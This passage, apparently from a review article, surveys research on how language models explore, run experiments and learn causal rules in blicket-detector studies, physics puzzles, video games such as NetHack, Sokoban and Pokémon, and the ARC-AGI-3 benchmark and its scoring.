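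The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the two-blicket rule than under the one-blicket rule. A program that always made the most informative move solved both kinds of game perfectly in a similar number of moves, so the two-blicket rule was not inherently harder to discover. The models seemed biased toward the one-blicket rule, and changing the prompt did not remove this bias.

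To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers gave them that program's record of tests in place of their own. All of them then did better under the two-blicket rule, so poor choice of tests had been part of the problem. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, though when it had to gather the evidence itself, it sometimes explored less efficiently than a program making random moves. GPT-4o explored the most efficiently of the language models but had trouble interpreting evidence, and it still did worse under the two-blicket rule when given ideal evidence.

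In the games with eight objects, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the information it gained (0.76) than with the number of different arrangements it tried (0.33).

### Are the models like adults?

GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models with people in an experiment where players watch tests instead of choosing them. The player first sees evidence about which rule a machine follows, then an ambiguous result with new objects. Suppose D alone does nothing, and D and F together turn the light on. If one blicket is enough to turn on the light, F is a blicket and D is not, but if the machine needs two, both are blickets. So a player who calls D a blicket must believe that the machine needs two.

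When the earlier evidence supported the two-blicket rule, four-year-olds usually drew the right conclusion, while adults and most of the models still leaned towards the one-blicket rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this bias from text written by adults. The similarity between the models' answers and the adults' is weak evidence for that explanation, since the study did not vary the models' training data.

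Later work shows that the adults' bias depends on how they get their evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had 306 adults use four objects to try to work out how a machine operated. Under the two-blicket rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Only 12% succeeded in a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead. Planning an experiment evidently helps little unless people see its result. GX-Chen and colleagues' models showed their bias even when they chose the tests and saw the results, while most adults who did so found the right objects.

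GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the model. They had the model propose many hypotheses, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then had to repeatedly choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible and cross off those that the result contradicted. When it started with enough different hypotheses, it explored better and did as well under the two-blicket rule as under the other rule. This worked because the list included hypotheses that the model would otherwise have neglected. Crossing off wrong hypotheses would not be enough in a game where the model cannot think of the right one, as often happened with the crank in James's dungeon.

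### Trying to prove a guess wrong

A related weakness is testing only cases that should work if the current guess is right. In a psychology experiment by Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Someone who guesses "even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. A better test would have been 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not the guess.

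*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested eleven models on games of this kind, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each model had 45 turns and a range of hidden rules. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the rule in 73% of games, and proposed 0.66 contradicting triples for every fitting one. Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules without extended reasoning and 41% with it, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

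A test that fits the player's guess can still show that the guess is wrong. If the player guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 will expose the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, where a habit of choosing such tests does more harm than it would with narrow rules.

The researchers then tried prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One was an instruction to pick a property of the player's last test and make the next test the opposite in that respect. Another was an instruction to work out two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. Among models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The prompt about opposites also made most of these models write more, which could account for some of its benefit, but QwQ-32B wrote less and still improved from 50%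 to 59%.

The same prompt helped some models more than others on the blicket detector. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning improved from 57% to 86%, while a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama 70B improved only from 41% to 43%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under this prompt in the number game. The trained models then did better on the blicket detector without the prompt, though not as well as with the prompt itself. The models had therefore learned something about how to choose tests, not just facts about numbers.

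### Newer models on the standard machine

Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same machine they gave their human participants. A player had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule. The human figures in the table come from the 51 participants per rule who chose their own tests. Each model played 24 games per rule.

| Player | Two-blicket rule | One-blicket rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 94% |
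| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 4% | 46% |

The paper emphasises that even strong models scored below the top human performers, but no model could have beaten these people because the paper selected them for having perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the participants as a whole on both rules. In the two-blicket games they solved, GPT-5 and the participants used about the same number of tests, 10.4 and 11.2 respectively. The estimate for GPT-5 is rough because its 24 games per rule covered six arrangements of blickets, each played four times.

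The other models still had much more trouble with the two-blicket rule, so the bias persisted in them. When they misidentified the objects, they usually got just one wrong. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard game under both rules, even without a special harness. The ordinary blicket detector was thus nearly a solved problem for the best models of late 2025, so researchers had to make the machine less predictable.

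### When the rule changes

In Alderete and colleagues' main variation, there are five objects, and the machine lights up only when A and B are used together. After the player makes it light up three times, the rule changes without warning, and A and B stop working. In an easy version, C alone now turns on the light. Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt found the new rule in 79 of the 81 games in which it kept testing after the change.

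A harder version requires C, D and E together, and the plain model succeeded in 22 of 30 games. In the other eight, it answered that all five objects were blickets. It had given up its old belief but had not identified which objects the new rule required. It could have done so in five tests by starting with all the objects on the machine and removing them one at a time, putting back any object whose removal turned off the light.

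The researchers then added a harness that took the model through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the answer. With the harness, the model solved 31 of the 33 games in which it saw evidence of the new rule. This gain supports the idea that the model had been weak at choosing tests. The results fit less well with the paper's argument that current agents cannot revise their whole framework, because no model that saw evidence after the change went back to the old answer.

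The plan also led to more answers that were wrong through bad luck. The rule changed on the third success, so a player who stopped at that moment gave an answer that had just become false, and it could not have discovered this by reasoning. This happened in 7 of 50 games with the plain prompt and 14 of 50 with the plan. The researchers reduced it to 3 of 50 by adding a second model, which watched for signs that the rule had changed and told the player to investigate. They had written the possibility of a rule change into the harness in advance, along with three other possibilities, so the player got a hint that it would not have in an unfamiliar game.

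That kind of help made little difference when the machine was unreliable. In this variation, A and B turn on the light only 70% of the time. The plain model solved 77% of the games, and the one with the full harness solved 73%. The second model flagged possible unreliability in 77% of the games, but the player did not make good use of the warning. Repeating each test a few times would usually have been enough, since a pair that works 70% of the time fails three times in a row only 2.7% of the time.

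In another variation, the player had to put A on the machine before B. The plain model solved 20% of these games and the one with the full harness solved 30%, but the difference could be due to chance. The models had almost always succeeded in an earlier run with a different set-up, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well they handle order in general. Still, the children's habits of repeating tests and changing the order, which seem wasteful, are what a player needs for such machines.

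*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses games that include further complications of real experiments, such as hidden common causes, biased selection of evidence and measurement errors. A hidden common cause, like the shortage in the toothpaste example, can mislead a player who only watches.

### Exploring before the question comes

With a blicket detector, the player knows from the start what it has to find out. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, in which the player instead explores without a goal and then has to use what it has learned. The paper's version of this test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some of which resemble arcade games while others simulate things such as growing plants. The player can move, click on a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it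 decides when to stop exploring.

The player knows what kind of task will follow, but not its details. Each of the 43 worlds comes with three tasks, and the three-room house can illustrate them:

- *Predicting a hidden part.* The player watches a recording of someone pulling the lever once and walking to the study, with the door covered up. It has to choose the correct final picture from six options.
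- *Detecting a change.* The player uses the house again, and at some point the lever stops working. It has to report the earliest step at which the house behaved differently, and gets partial credit for a late answer.
- *Planning.* The player has to bring about a given state, such as an open door, and can no longer reset.

WorldTest uses a function τ(*M*, ξ) = (*M′*, *R*, *H*), which takes the original world *M* and the details of a question ξ and produces an altered world *M′*, a scoring rule *R* and a number of steps *H*. The score depends only on what the player does in the altered world, so the player can keep its knowledge in any form, and nobody has to judge whether its written explanation is correct.

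Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and all three kinds of task, and was often close to perfect. That score was the 80th percentile among the twenty people who attempted each problem, which the researchers chose because some participants had made little effort. Each model had only one attempt. People saw moving pictures, while the models read grids of colour names, usually 16 by 16. The gap between a typical person and a model with equally convenient information is probably smaller than the reported gap.

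The records of play are better evidence that people and models used different methods. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions by the researchers' count, which treats clicks on different cells as different actions. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, compared with 3 for o3.

A reset lets the player run a controlled experiment, like the one with the lever in the three-room house, from the same starting state each time. People did something like this, as their actions before and after a reset overlapped by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Waiting is also an experiment, because it shows what changes when the player does nothing.

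The models' written reasoning suggests that they considered clicks and movements informative but overlooked resets and waiting. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this oversight caused the lower scores. The researchers could test this by requiring models to reset and repeat their actions, or by taking the reset button away from people.

Some models also failed to revise their beliefs. In the prediction task, they sometimes noticed that a recording contradicted a rule they had worked out, then used the rule anyway. The paper gives examples of this reasoning but does not count how often it happened. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently with the changing blicket detector, perhaps because it was a newer model or because a light that stops working is harder to dismiss.

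In 18 of the 43 worlds, the average score did not rise steadily with the model's price. These models are all from 2025, and the blicket studies did not test any model newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can't infer from their scores how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would explore a new grid world.

### Predicting an outcome and causing it

AutumnBench tests prediction and planning separately, but many physics games test them together. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests vision-language models in six physical environments, including *Angry Birds*, *Cut the Rope* and a simulated pool table. In PHYRE, another of the six, the model adds an object to a scene to set off a chain reaction that achieves a goal. The model chooses one of 25 grid cells for the object and one of five sizes, so there are 125 possible moves.

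Finding a move that produces a desired result is harder than predicting what a given move will do, even for a player that predicts well. Suppose that 5 of the 125 moves work, and that the player judges 90% of the working moves and 90% of the failing ones correctly. On average, it will expect success from 4.5 of the working moves and 12 of the 120 failing ones. If it picks at random among the moves it expects to work, it will succeed about 27% of the time.

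I-PHYRE, another of the environments, adds timing. The player must remove obstacles in the right order and at precise moments, so it can correctly predict what removing a block will do and still fail by acting too late. *DeepPHY* simplifies the controls by labelling the blocks, motors and other parts the player can use. This reduces the chance that a model interprets the scene correctly but cannot express its move.

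PHYRE also allows several attempts, so a failed move can serve as an experiment. If the object rolls left instead of right, the player can use that result to choose the next position. The final score alone does not show whether the player did so. A tester could find out by asking the player to predict the outcome before every attempt, then checking whether the predictions improve and whether the next move follows from them.

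## Full video games: NetHack, Sokoban and Pokémon

A full video game can last for thousands of moves, shows the player pictures and follows rules that people have written about for decades. In a game that long, one false belief can cause many mistakes. The pictures make it hard to tell whether a model reasoned badly or misread the image. Written guides give a model knowledge it did not have to discover, but how much they help depends on the game. *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new dungeon each time, so a guide can teach its rules but not its layout. *Pokémon Red* has the same map every time, and guides describe all of it.

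### BALROG, and knowing without doing

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested models on six games that vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest, BabyAI, the player follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key". People learn it in seconds, and a task takes about ten turns. The hardest is NetHack, which people need years to master and where a full game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The other four are text games made with *TextWorld*, a survival game called Crafter, short NetHack tasks called MiniHack, and Baba Is AI, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

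A model scores 0 or 100 on each task in BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI, and gets partial credit in the other three environments. Epoch AI's *BALROG* explains that credit in NetHack depends on the deepest dungeon level the player reaches (out of 50) and the player's experience level (out of 30). Every model would have scored zero in NetHack without partial credit. The best model, o1-preview, averaged about 1.6%.

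These 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models, but the errors show which skills the games require. When models had to find a coin in a house, they returned to rooms they had already searched and missed whole areas. They let monsters corner them in narrow corridors, where a player can avoid being surrounded. None solved any Boxoban puzzles, a MiniHack task in which one bad push of a box can make the level impossible. They also made little use of what they learned about cause and effect. For example, a NetHack player who drinks an unknown potion and is paralysed can throw the next potion of that kind at a monster, but the models struggled to form such plans.

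Paglieri and colleagues also added a picture of the current state to the text description. The table shows each model's average progress as a percentage.

| Model | Text | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

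The models received the picture in addition to the full text, so the large drops for GPT-4o and the Llama models suggest that it confused them. But the two columns cover slightly different games, because the TextWorld games have no pictures. Both Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld after Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe. Without that zero, Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average would rise to 25.2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's to 17.6, so the picture probably hurt Flash and didn't help Pro. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have benefited from the picture.

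The paper's best-known finding is that models failed to act on what they knew. Models often left the NetHack dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game. They also died from eating rotten food. When the researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly described both as dangerous. Some models died from overeating even though the prompt had warned them against it.

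A question about rotten food mentions the danger, but during play the model has to notice that the food is rotten. In NetHack, a dead monster is usually safe to eat at first and becomes dangerous later. The harness showed only the last 16 observations, so a model may have known the rule but lost track of when the monster died. This does not explain why some models ignored a warning in the prompt. The gap between how models answer questions and how they play probably has more than one cause, and the causes cannot be distinguished from the separate questions alone.

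### Sokoban and Tetris, with and without help

In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on Sokoban, *Tetris*, *Super Mario Bros*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*. Its harness has parts that researchers can switch on and off. For the board games, the perception part replaces the picture with a text table built from the game's data, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory part supplies recent moves and written lessons from past mistakes. Researchers can also run a model with or without long reasoning.

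With no help, 40% of runs by models that accept images did no better than random play. The table shows how the scores changed in the two most spatial games. Random play scores 0 in Sokoban and 10.2 in Tetris.

| Model | Sokoban, no help | Sokoban, memory | Sokoban, text board | Sokoban, both | Tetris, no help | Tetris, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 25.3 |
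| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 14.0 |

The text board raised o4-mini's Sokoban score fourfold and Gemini's sixfold, while memory alone improved neither. These two models could plan some pushes but could not reliably see where the boxes were. GPT-4o still scored zero when given every coordinate, so perception was not its only problem. With the full harness, all nine models that reason at length before answering scored above zero in Sokoban, and all four that do not scored zero. The two groups differ in other ways too, but planning ahead should matter in Sokoban because a hasty push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

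The Tetris scores are harder to explain because the published comparison tests both parts of the harness only together. The harness helped o4-mini and Gemini a lot and GPT-4o not at all. In the memory part, o3 wrote the lessons for every model, so a weaker model that improved with them may have benefited from o3's understanding of the game.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified versions of the two games. Training on 6 × 6 Sokoban boards raised its score on them from 11.3 to 24.2, and its score on larger boards from 5.9 to 9.0. The same training raised its score on the simplest Tetris from 9.0 to 17.6, but its score on Tetris with two kinds of piece rose only from 4.7 to 5.1. Training on Tetris raised its Sokoban score only from 11.3 to 13.3.

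*lmgame-Bench* presents this as evidence that spatial reasoning and planning carry over from one game to another, but the results on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking problems, suggest that the model may mostly have learned to read grids. Sokoban training raised the Blocksworld score from 9.0 to 29.5 when the problems were two-dimensional layouts, but left it at about 64 when they were ordinary text. Better planning should have raised the text score too. Scores on database queries fell from 25.0 to 17.5.

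### Pokémon: stairs, trees and notes

*Pokémon Red* shows a world of towns, caves and buildings from above. The player trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and defeats a final group of trainers. To pass some obstacles, the player needs a particular ability, such as cutting down a tree or pushing a boulder. David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at the game in February 2025. He chose not to program a route because that would have tested only how well Claude follows instructions, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

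In one run, Claude got out of a cave called Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player to a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital. Claude then concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted all its notes on the cave. It was actually back on the side where it had started, and the notes would have helped it on the next attempt.

Other models did no better. For *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous researcher ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in nearly the same harness, which coloured walkable squares cyan and blocked squares red. The game starts in a bedroom with a staircase in the back right corner. All three models usually walked to the bed or a plant, confident that the stairs were there, and spent 50 to 70 actions in the room before they found the real stairs by chance. They also kept trying to walk through red squares. The maps they drew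 had inconsistent coordinates and often pointed the wrong way.

A mistake in the conversation history could influence a model's actions more than the current image did. o3 recorded the balls containing the starting Pokémon two squares too far left, then searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions while the balls were in view. o3 was the best of the three models at recalling earlier text, but here that hurt its performance. Claude was quicker to drop an assumption that wasn't leading to progress.

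Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, took much better notes and recognised doors and buildings on sight. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) reports that it still spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym because it missed a tree it could cut down. It correctly identified cutting as part of the solution, but tried to cut through the roof. More than 13,000 steps later, it returned from another part of the game and found the tree almost at once. The tree had also been on screen during the first visit, but Claude was searching for an open path then and apparently ignored everything else. In another building, after hours of searching for a lift, it mistook a grey wall for the lift doors.

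### Switches and boulders

The game also has a version of the distant lever. In a ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps there. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), it could not connect its switch presses to changes in the barriers, and it kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes. Those notes misled it on later visits, so spending more time there did not bring it closer to learning the rule.

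*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini handled a similar puzzle in *Pokémon Crystal* by writing a truth table. A truth table for such a puzzle lists every combination of switch positions and which doors are open in each. A player with a correct table can look up the current combination instead of remembering what its last few presses did. The table is a very simple world model, and Gemini wrote it in an ordinary notepad without being asked. The puzzles and harnesses differ, so the contrast does not prove that Gemini reasons better about causes than Claude.

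After the mansion, Opus 4.5 won all eight badges and then got stuck on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave. In these puzzles, which resemble Sokoban, the player pushes a boulder onto a switch to open a barrier. Opus 4.5 was still in the cave at 230,000 steps, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026). Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps and got stuck in the same place.

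Viewers disagree about why. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* says that neither model could see the switches. One commenter on the post reports that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd-looking tile, considered that it might be an item, then dismissed it as decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, but deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the commenter is right, better vision alone would not have solved the puzzle, because the model also needed to reason that the one unusual tile in a room with a boulder was worth trying.

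Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle before it kept pushing a boulder to the left, although it had written in its notes that the switch was on the left. It was also the first Claude model to understand that trainers start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight. Earlier Claude models had treated these fights as random.

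Part of Opus 4.7's success may have been luck. When earlier models were stuck in caves, they often used an ability called Dig to escape, and leaving the cave reset its puzzles. Opus 4.7 had thrown Dig away to make room in its bag. Hershey had also given it tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and had let it press more buttons in one step. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness.

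### What each harness supplied

Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished *Pokémon Blue*, a near-identical version of Red, a year earlier. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, ran it in a harness with detailed text labels and a text map. Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) that nobody could compare Gemini's progress with Claude's, because each model received different information about the game.

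Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how much help Gemini had. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours. Gemini could make little use of the raw pixels, so the harness translated the screen into text using data from the game's memory. When Zhang removed the pictures for part of the run, Gemini played about as well as before. Its success is therefore strong evidence that it can plan from text, but almost no evidence that it can understand images. Separate copies of Gemini handled long routes and boulder puzzles, and found paths of up to 150 actions.

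OpenAI's models soon became much faster. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5.1 then finished the longer *Pokémon Crystal* in 108 hours, about three times as long as a person needs. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* attributes much of this speed to a minimap that fills in as the model explores and a prompt to explore everything first. The model always has an accurate, readable map, so it never has to build one from pictures.

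By 2026 some models needed far less help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post mainly about memory settings, mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game in a vision-only harness. The table compares these runs.

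| Finished by | Model | Game | Spatial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Screen as text, text map, route and boulder helpers |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Minimap, map markers, navigation helper |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Highlighted walkable squares, zoom, saved screenshots |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | None reported |

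The last two rows show that models can finish such a game without software to read the screen for them. Two years earlier, giving GPT-4o a picture had made it play worse.

Karten and colleagues measured the effect of the harness more directly, on 31 milestones in *Pokémon Emerald*. With a minimal harness, the Pro version of Gemini 3 reached 98% of them at a typical cost of $215. When it could also rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes during play, it reached all of them for $130. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20% with the minimal harness and did worse with every richer version. The quality of a harness that a model builds for itself depends on how well the model can judge what went wrong. The researchers included a text map of the nearby squares even in the minimal harness to compensate for weak spatial reasoning, so the 98% result did not rely on vision alone.

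### Playing without a guide

A harness cannot remove what a model learned about a game in training. In the blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), Hu describes a small replication that gave Fable 5 one screenshot of FireRed and the model's own notes at each turn. The model won the first badge on turn 1,785. On turn 78, it wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and deliver it, 141 turns before the game mentioned the parcel. Hu's prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. The model's notes also used the English names of towns and characters, although the game was in Chinese.

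Fable 5 still had to find its way through each area from the screen, and it learned by bumping into ledges that it could cross them only downwards. Remembering the plot gave it the next destination, which removes much of the need to explore. Memory can also do harm. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini seemed to invent fewer facts when prompted to play as a complete newcomer.

To see how Fable 5 would do without a guide, Hu (*The Brave Wanderer*, 2026) ran it in the same harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026. In 2,000 turns it got as far as a person does in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It described itself as blocked 905 times, up from 264 in FireRed. On turn 456 it walked past a Pokémon Center. More than 1,100 turns later, a character sent it to that building, and it went the wrong way. Near the end it was still guessing that an unexplored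 staircase might lead to the town.

Hu concludes that the model's weak point is turning pixels into a map. Lost records are another possible explanation, because the harness replaced the conversation with a summary every 20 turns and discarded the pictures. The model could keep the location of the Pokémon Center only by writing it down, and on turn 456 it had no reason to think it would need that location. Giving the model a map that fills in automatically would show how much of the trouble came from lost records. If the model still went the wrong way with the town marked on the map, poor memory could not be the whole explanation.

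The comparison is also based on one run of each game, and Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game opens with a harder maze. Games released after a model's training avoid some of these problems but may test other skills. OpenAI's post cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The run is good evidence that the model can plan in a game without having read a guide to it, but *Slay the Spire 2* is a card game and involves little navigation.

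Hu's next experiment, which keeps FireRed's graphics and rules but rearranges its map, would be a cleaner test because a model relying on memory would head for a town that is no longer there. Running it with and without a text map, as *lmgame-Bench* does for Sokoban, would also distinguish problems reading the screen from problems with navigation.

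## ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions, and the first results

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, in March 2026. It designed the games so that no player would have the kind of prior knowledge that Fable 5 had of Oak's Parcel, long before *FireRed* mentioned it. The foundation's own studio made every game by hand. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. In the blicket games and AutumnBench, by contrast, players know what kind of task they face.

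### The screen, the controls and the levels

On each turn the game shows a *frame*, a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, or several frames in sequence if something moves across the screen. The player replies with one action, which can be one of up to five keys, a click on a cell, or an undo, depending on the game. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the game lists the available actions but does not mark which cells respond to a click. A game controlled by clicks therefore has 4,096 possible moves on every turn.

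The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They assumed only that players understand objects, simple geometry, everyday physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They also tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) defines a *mechanic* as a condition paired with a change. For example, a tile might rotate any object that lands on it, wherever the tile is. To learn a mechanic, a player must learn both parts. After seeing one object rotate on one tile, the player still has to work out whether the tile, the object or the position mattered.

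The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing models through their companies' servers and another 55 fully private for a competition. All official scores come from these hidden games. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them, to guard against contamination.

### Learning to play ls20

The foundation gives each public game a four-character name that reveals nothing about it. In ls20, the player has four arrow keys and sees a map of coloured shapes. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), the shapes turn out to include a key, an exit door and a "transformer" that changes the key's shape. A bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts.

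The player's first task is spatial. It has to press the arrows to find out which shape it controls and which cells block it, then work out a route around the walls. A player who does this perfectly can still fail to finish the level, because the door needs a key of the right shape. The player has to discover this, along with which shape the door requires and that the transformer changes the key. Like the lever in the three-room house, the transformer matters because it affects whether the player can get through a door somewhere else.

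The bar counts down as the player moves. At first it is a distraction, because the player might mistake it for a measure of progress. The second level adds objects that refill the bar, which makes the length of a route important. On the third level, the key must also have the right colour. In the version that Rudakov and colleagues tested, the last level shows only part of the map, so the player has to remember the rest.

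Finishing a level is the only sign that the player has done something right, and on the first level it is a weak sign because players can win by luck. The foundation mapped the states a player can reach on that level and calculated that random play wins 1 time in 355. It accepts some lucky wins on tutorial levels, but on later levels it wanted random play to win no more than 1 time in 10,000.

In another game, ft09, the player clicks on tiles instead of moving around a map. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to realise that these patterned tiles are instructions for the rest of the picture.

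### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The foundation scores players by *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE. For level *l*, let *hₗ* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *aₗ* the number the model took. The technical report gives the level score as

*Sₗ* = min(1.15, *hₗ* / *aₗ*)²

and a level that the model does not complete scores 0. Each level has a weight *wₗ* = *l*, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. If the model completes the first *k* of a game's *n* levels, its score for the game is

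*E* = min( (*w₁* + … + *wₖ*) / (*w₁* + … + *wₙ*), (*w₁S₁* + … + *wₙSₙ*) / (*w₁* + … + *wₙ*) ).

The benchmark score is the average of *E* over all games. The first term inside the brackets is a ceiling that prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the ones it finished.

As written, the first formula squares the cap too, so a level could score up to 1.15², or about 1.32. But the report's text gives the maximum as 115%, and *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, gives the level score as min(1.15, (*hₗ* / *aₗ*)²). In the example below, which uses that version, the model completes three levels of a six-level game.

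| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 to 6 | – | not completed | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the model scores 4.65 / 21, or 22.1%. With the cap squared, it would score 23.0%. Even if it played those three levels perfectly, it could score at most 6 / 21, or 28.6%, although they are half of the game.

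### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The human figure means that for each game, at least two people completed all the levels on their first try, not that an average person would score 100%.

The foundation recruited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each game. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. People had one attempt at each game, during which they could restart the current level. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop. The foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people solved.

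ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* later reported results for the 25 public games. Adding up its table gives 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. The success rate is probably lower on the hidden games, which are harder.

These people might have done better if they'd had more reason to persist. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the whole study lasted less than six minutes, well short of the time limit. The $5 bonus also gave people a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one, and the foundation excluded the sessions in which they did this most blatantly.

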